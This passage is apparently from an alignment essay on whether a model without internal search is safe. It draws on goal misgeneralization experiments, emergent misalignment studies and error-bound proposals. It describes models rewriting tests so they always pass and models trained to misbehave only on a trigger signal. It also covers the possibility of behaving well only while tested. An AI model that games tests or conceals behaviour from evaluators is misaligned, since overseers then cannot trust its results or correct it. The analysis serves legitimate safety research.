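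Another approach is to limit a system's errors without determining whether it contains an optimizer. Michael Cohen proposed an algorithm of this kind in 2021. It keeps the leading hypotheses, say 100 of them, and makes a prediction only when they all agree. Otherwise it refers the question to a person. If at least one of the hypotheses is harmless and always right, a harmful one can only match the correct prediction or prevent the algorithm from making one.

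With neural networks, each hypothesis could be a model from a separate training run. If each run independently had a 10 per cent chance of producing a safe model, ten runs would have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one, and 44 runs a 99 per cent chance. But Demski and Hubinger both expect runs of the same method to be safe or unsafe together, so adding runs might help very little. Demski also doubts that any hypothesis will always be right about something as complicated as the world. His most serious objection is that a harmful hypothesis could choose when to prevent an answer, for instance by making a self-driving car ask for help in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre.

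Supporters of error bounds acknowledge that neural networks don't currently have them. One supporter suggested training a predictor on many artificial worlds, so that its failure rate in training would bound its failure rate in use. This assumes that the real world resembles a random draw from the artificial ones. Hubinger replied that any competitive system would have access to information about the real world, such as the date or whether someone had factored RSA-2048, and could use it to tell that training was over.

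## What a model that passes could still do wrong

Suppose a developer has a model with no internal search and can prove it. That makes the model safe only if catastrophes require internal search. The argument that they do goes roughly like this:

1. To cause a catastrophe in a situation that training did not cover, a model has to act competently there. A model that has merely broken down gets stuck or acts at random.
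2. Acting competently means picking out, from everything the model could do, the few actions that work in that situation.
3. Picking them out requires internal search, because stored rules fit only the situations that produced them.
4. A model without internal search therefore can't cause a catastrophe in a new situation.

There is good support for the first premise. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around every obstacle and kept losing points. Doing nothing would have cost it less. (There is an exception for models that control something dangerous,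 such as a power grid, where plain incompetence could be disastrous. A ban on search would not help with that.)

The third premise is much weaker, because a model can pursue a wrong goal competently by following a rule.

### Keys and chests

The standard example is Matthew Barnett's 2019 maze game, in which an agent earns a point for each chest it opens. Any key opens any chest, but each key works only once. In training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. In a hypothetical level with five keys and ten chests, the agent can open at most five chests. A network that just heads for the nearest key will run into enough chests on the way to score close to five.

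If we reverse the numbers, so that there are ten keys and five chests, the highest possible score is still five, but half the keys are useless. A network with the same rule collects all ten. It moves through the maze as well as ever and is only following its rule, though someone watching would say that it wants keys.

This was only a thought experiment. When a commenter on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* asked for a realistic case of dangerous generalization without a mesa-optimizer, Barnett admitted that he had not argued the point adequately and was still looking for examples.

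Langosco, Koch and colleagues built the game and trained a network on it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The network saw only the current screen and had no memory. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The network went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chests. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

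The table lists other experiments from the two studies. They are several years old but are still the clearest demonstrations that a model can keep its abilities while losing its intended goal.

| Task | What training looked like | What changed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a coin | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Find cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
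| Reach a yellow line | Only yellow lines | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89 per cent of the time |
| Collect apples, avoid monsters | Short episodes, monsters nearly always present | Long episodes, most monsters destroyed | Kept collecting shields it no longer needed |
| Chop trees that grow back | Agent too clumsy to chop many | Agent became skilled | Chopped down nearly all of them |
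| Work out a sum, asking for unknown values | Ten examples with two unknowns each | No unknowns, as in 6 + 2 | Asked "What's 6?" |

In every case the reward or the instructions were correct. Langosco and colleagues give two prerequisites for this kind of failure, and search is not one of them. Training has to be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some other goal has to correlate with the intended one in training but not afterwards.

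The definitions don't mention search either. Shah and colleagues explicitly say that theirs doesn't require an internal representation of a goal. Langosco's group tests whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed table of responses. In a simple grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's former location had a 99.99 per cent probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7 per cent for a path that wandered at random. The test considers only behaviour, so a network that does no search could easily count as goal-directed.

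None of this proves that the trained networks didn't search. Langosco and colleagues say that goals can go wrong without mesa-optimization, but also that their experiments don't address mesa-optimization. The lack of a memory doesn't rule out search either, since Leela's chess network looks ahead in a single forward pass.

The training method in the coin game used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent stood against the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the actor moved the agent straight through it in all 114 cases where the agent got that far. So the component that estimated consequences was not choosing the moves, and an inspector who read the agent's goal from the critic would have got it wrong.

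Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside a network that finds cheese in mazes. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese, and could redirect the network by changing a single activation. They concluded that the network pursued several goals depending on context, and that these goals were represented redundantly across the network. They did not test for search, but a collection of context-dependent goals looks more like a set of learned responses than like one objective guiding a search.

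A defender of the third premise can say that all these situations were close to training. The mazes had the same walls and controls, so old skills still worked, but defeating five layers of prison security might need something new. That seems right, but it supports only a weaker premise, that *some* dangerous actions require search. It doesn't follow from the weaker premise that a search-free model is safe.

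### Misaligned generalization in language models

More recent work on language models provides more realistic cases. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme among its suggestions.

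To find the cause, they used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after this training. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most effective one represents a "toxic persona". Adding this feature to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the problem. Further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code.

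In this account, a persona is a direction in the activations, and nothing compares options. Other accounts don't involve comparing options either. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that only 7 to 27 per cent of features shifted, and that features for refusing requests and responding to a crisis became weaker. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a rival explanation without personas, in which training one feature also affects others stored nearby in the network.

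*Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that persona directions give access to large repertoires of reasoning already present in the weights. If that reasoning includes search, a toxic persona might use it to plan something harmful. The repertoire of a model that had passed inspection would contain no search, but it could still contain everything the model had learned about fraud.

Reward hacking is a second source of evidence. A model that hacks its reward gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its trainers measure success. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. At first the models wrote new tests that their own programs failed. They went back to honest attempts, which seldom succeeded on hard problems, and after about 25 training steps they replaced the tests with statements that always pass.

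The researchers looked for three concepts in the models' activations: taking shortcuts, deceiving and being evaluated. Taking shortcuts tracked the hacking best, separating hacks from other answers with a score of 97 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Wu and Tang think the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking rather than as deliberate strategy.

Another study comes closer to finding an internal evaluator. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with flawed tests and measured three abilities during training. The model could judge whether a solution was correct by about step 27, predict whether the tests would accept it by step 47, and reason about how to exploit the difference by step 103. Sustained hacking began only at step 164.

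The researchers could read all three abilities from activations before the model answered. Removing the corresponding directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed ordinary programming accuracy, which fell from 0.61 to 0.59. But it also made the model fail more tests honestly.

Predicting a grader's verdict and judging a solution are two parts of a search. Beigi and colleagues measured these abilities by asking about one fixed solution at a time, and did not show the model comparing several solutions before choosing one. None of these studies identified an internal search, but they don't show that search was absent, because most looked for directions that represent a concept, which is a poor way to find a process. If the persona account is right, an inspector could rule out search perfectly and still leave the cause of the misbehaviour in place.

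### Strategy learned by imitation

A network can store more complex rules than "go to the nearest key". A network trained on a planner's choices can learn the results of planning without doing any planning itself, as the chess transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates may have done.

*Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) shows how to do this deliberately, by training a network to imitate a slow planner. The task is to choose what to examine next when the number of examinations is limited. A good planner accounts for what can still be examined after each choice, which is slow to compute. The researchers let a network make the choices, computed what the planner would have chosen in each situation the network reached, added those answers to the training data and trained the network again. The finished network replaces the planner's calculation with a quick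 forward pass.

A model could learn unwanted behaviour in the same way. Human text contains many examples of people who flatter, bluff, hide their intentions and behave well only while someone is watching. A model can learn when such behaviour is likely to come next in a text without working out for itself why the behaviour is useful.

Beren Millidge nevertheless expects amortized policies to be safer than direct optimizers. Extra computing power only makes such a policy better at matching the distribution of its training data. If dangerous actions are rare in that data, better training makes them rarer in the model. The main risk is misgeneralization, and Millidge thinks current networks can't generalize accurately far from their training data.

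*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (2023) provides some support for this. Without a model of their environment, its agents learned to reach a goal while hiding from an observer which goal it was. But when an agent strayed from the paths it had explored in training, its moves neither hid the goal nor brought the agent closer to it. So an agent can learn deception as a habit, and the habit can fail in unfamiliar situations.

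One reply to Millidge is that any behaviour can be described as modelling a distribution, including that of a dangerous planner, so the description alone offers no assurance and moves the whole problem into the choice of data. Another is that current models imitate human planners so well that they probably do something close to search in the forward pass. Only the first reply applies to a model that has really met the condition. A simpler difficulty is that staying close to the training data is only reassuring if the data contains nothing very harmful, since a model could run a well-known fraud on a million people without any originality.

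Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* makes the best case against worrying about imitators. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. A model that took control and then let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of a person, which an advanced imitator should not be.

Cohen and Hutter also rebut stories in which part of an imitator develops its own plans. In one, the imitator has a part that decides what to think about next, which accurate prediction requires. That part has accurate prediction as its goal and realizes that it could predict better by taking over the world. They reply that the part would first have to believe that its choices affect the world. It has only ever seen them affect the computation it belongs to, and the theory that they affect nothing else is simpler and fits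 the evidence just as well. Detailed knowledge of the Earth wouldn't change this, because the part would still need an additional account of what would happen on Earth if it chose differently.

This is a serious argument, but it doesn't support the condition. If it works, an imitator is safe because of what it imitates, whether or not it searches. The argument also concerns only extinction, so it doesn't rule out the harms that people do commit. Thousands of copies acting together might do things that no single person could, even if each copy imitated a person faithfully. Most current language models are also not pure imitators, because developers train them further with reinforcement learning.

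### Search built from parts that don't search

A model without internal search can also become part of a system that searches. The simplest way is best-of-n sampling, in which a program samples n answers from a model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a company uses a model to write sales emails. One draft in 100 contains a convincing lie. A second model predicts how many customers will buy after reading each draft, and it gives the lie the highest score because lies of this kind sell. The chance that the company sends a lie is the chance that at least one draft contains one:

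1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

| Drafts per email | Chance that the chosen email contains the lie |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

An inspector could examine every part and find no search, because the first model writes one draft at a time, the second rates one draft at a time, and the program only picks the highest rating. But the whole system generates several options for the company, predicts what each would lead to, and acts on the comparison, which is what the proposed wording prohibits inside a model.

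Training can also build the result into the weights. If the company trains the first model on the winning drafts from batches of 100, and the model imitates them perfectly, about 63 per cent of its first drafts will contain the lie. It will still do no search, so it will still pass. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because it trains a model to produce directly what a search with the same scorer would have selected.

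A model can generate and compare plans itself by writing out several and then choosing between them. The Scientist AI design divides this work between its generator and its estimator.

To cover such cases, the condition would have to apply to everything that takes part in a decision: the model, the sampling program, the scorer, any notes that one run leaves for the next, the programs the model writes, and any other models it consults. Banning search in all of these would be a severe restriction, because it would prohibit AlphaGo Zero's tree search and much ordinary written reasoning. A ban on hidden search alone is practical because it leaves these kinds of search available.

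The alternative is to allow a search outside the weights if people can read the options and the scores, and have checked what the scores reward. In the email example, someone would have to notice that predicted sales are a bad criterion. This is the problem of choosing the right objective, which excluding optimizers was partly meant to avoid. Checking is also harder than it sounds, since Beigi and colleagues found that about a third of the exploits their model could explain when asked were missing from its chain of thought. And a developer who publishes a model's weights can't enforce these conditions, because anyone can ask the model for 500 drafts and pick one.

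### Whether testing would catch the rest

Defenders of the condition have a good reply to all these examples. They can say that it was only meant to prevent deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model defeats the ordinary methods of finding faults. A model that collects too many keys isn't hiding anything, so developers can discover the problem by testing and correct it by training. One commenter on Barnett's post held a similar view, saying that all the models they were most worried about do search, at least to the extent that people do.

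The experiments partly support this. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failures in the coin game. The agent that collected useless shields had trained on 25-step episodes, while one trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost perfectly.

But testers have to know what to vary. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), most levels with ten keys and three chests distinguish an agent that values keys from one that values only chests, but most levels with three keys and ten chests barely do. A tester could run a million levels of the second kind and learn almost nothing about the agent's goal. In a real task, testers may not know which feature corresponds to the keys. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs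 about how to get it, so the test scores may also treat a means as an end.

Some failures also leave no chance to try again. The tree-chopping agent had no separate test phase, and it created the new situation itself as it became more skilled. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it chopped down every tree.

A good test result may not last either. When Beigi and colleagues switched their model to a correct reward, its hacking rate fell from 40 per cent to 3 per cent, but it could still explain the exploits when asked. When they restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned within 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time. An accurate test of the well-behaved version would still have been misleading about how the model would behave after a little more training.

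The reply also depends on what its defenders mean by deception. In the 2019 sense, a model without search can't be deceptively aligned, but it could still behave differently in tests than it does later. A stored rule to behave well when the input looks like a test would be enough. Researchers have trained models to misbehave only when they see a particular signal, and Beigi and colleagues cite evidence that safety training can make such models better at recognizing when to misbehave instead of removing the behaviour. On this reading, the condition does what its defenders promise, but testing doesn't catch every other kind of misbehaviour.

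It would be circular to answer that a model must be searching in some sense if it can tell tests from real use and act on the difference. Search would then mean whatever makes a model dangerous and hard to test, and an inspector looking for options and comparisons would still pass the model with the stored rule. The third premise could be defended in the same way. If competently pursuing a goal in a new situation counts as search, the premise is true, but the key-collecting network then fails the condition because of its behaviour, and looking inside it becomes pointless.

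The reply holds as a narrower claim about where deception comes from. A model whose training hasn't taught it to treat tests differently could still start to do so if it compared its options and found that behaving well for now would better serve its goals. If it can't make that comparison, it can't become deceptive in this way, and its remaining faults should show up in any test that includes the situations that trigger them. For a small network trained from scratch on one narrow task, developers might be able to establish that training taught no such habit. Establishing this for a language model is much harder, because its training data includes many descriptions of people who behave well only while someone is watching, and reinforcement learning may have rewarded it for working out what a grader will accept.
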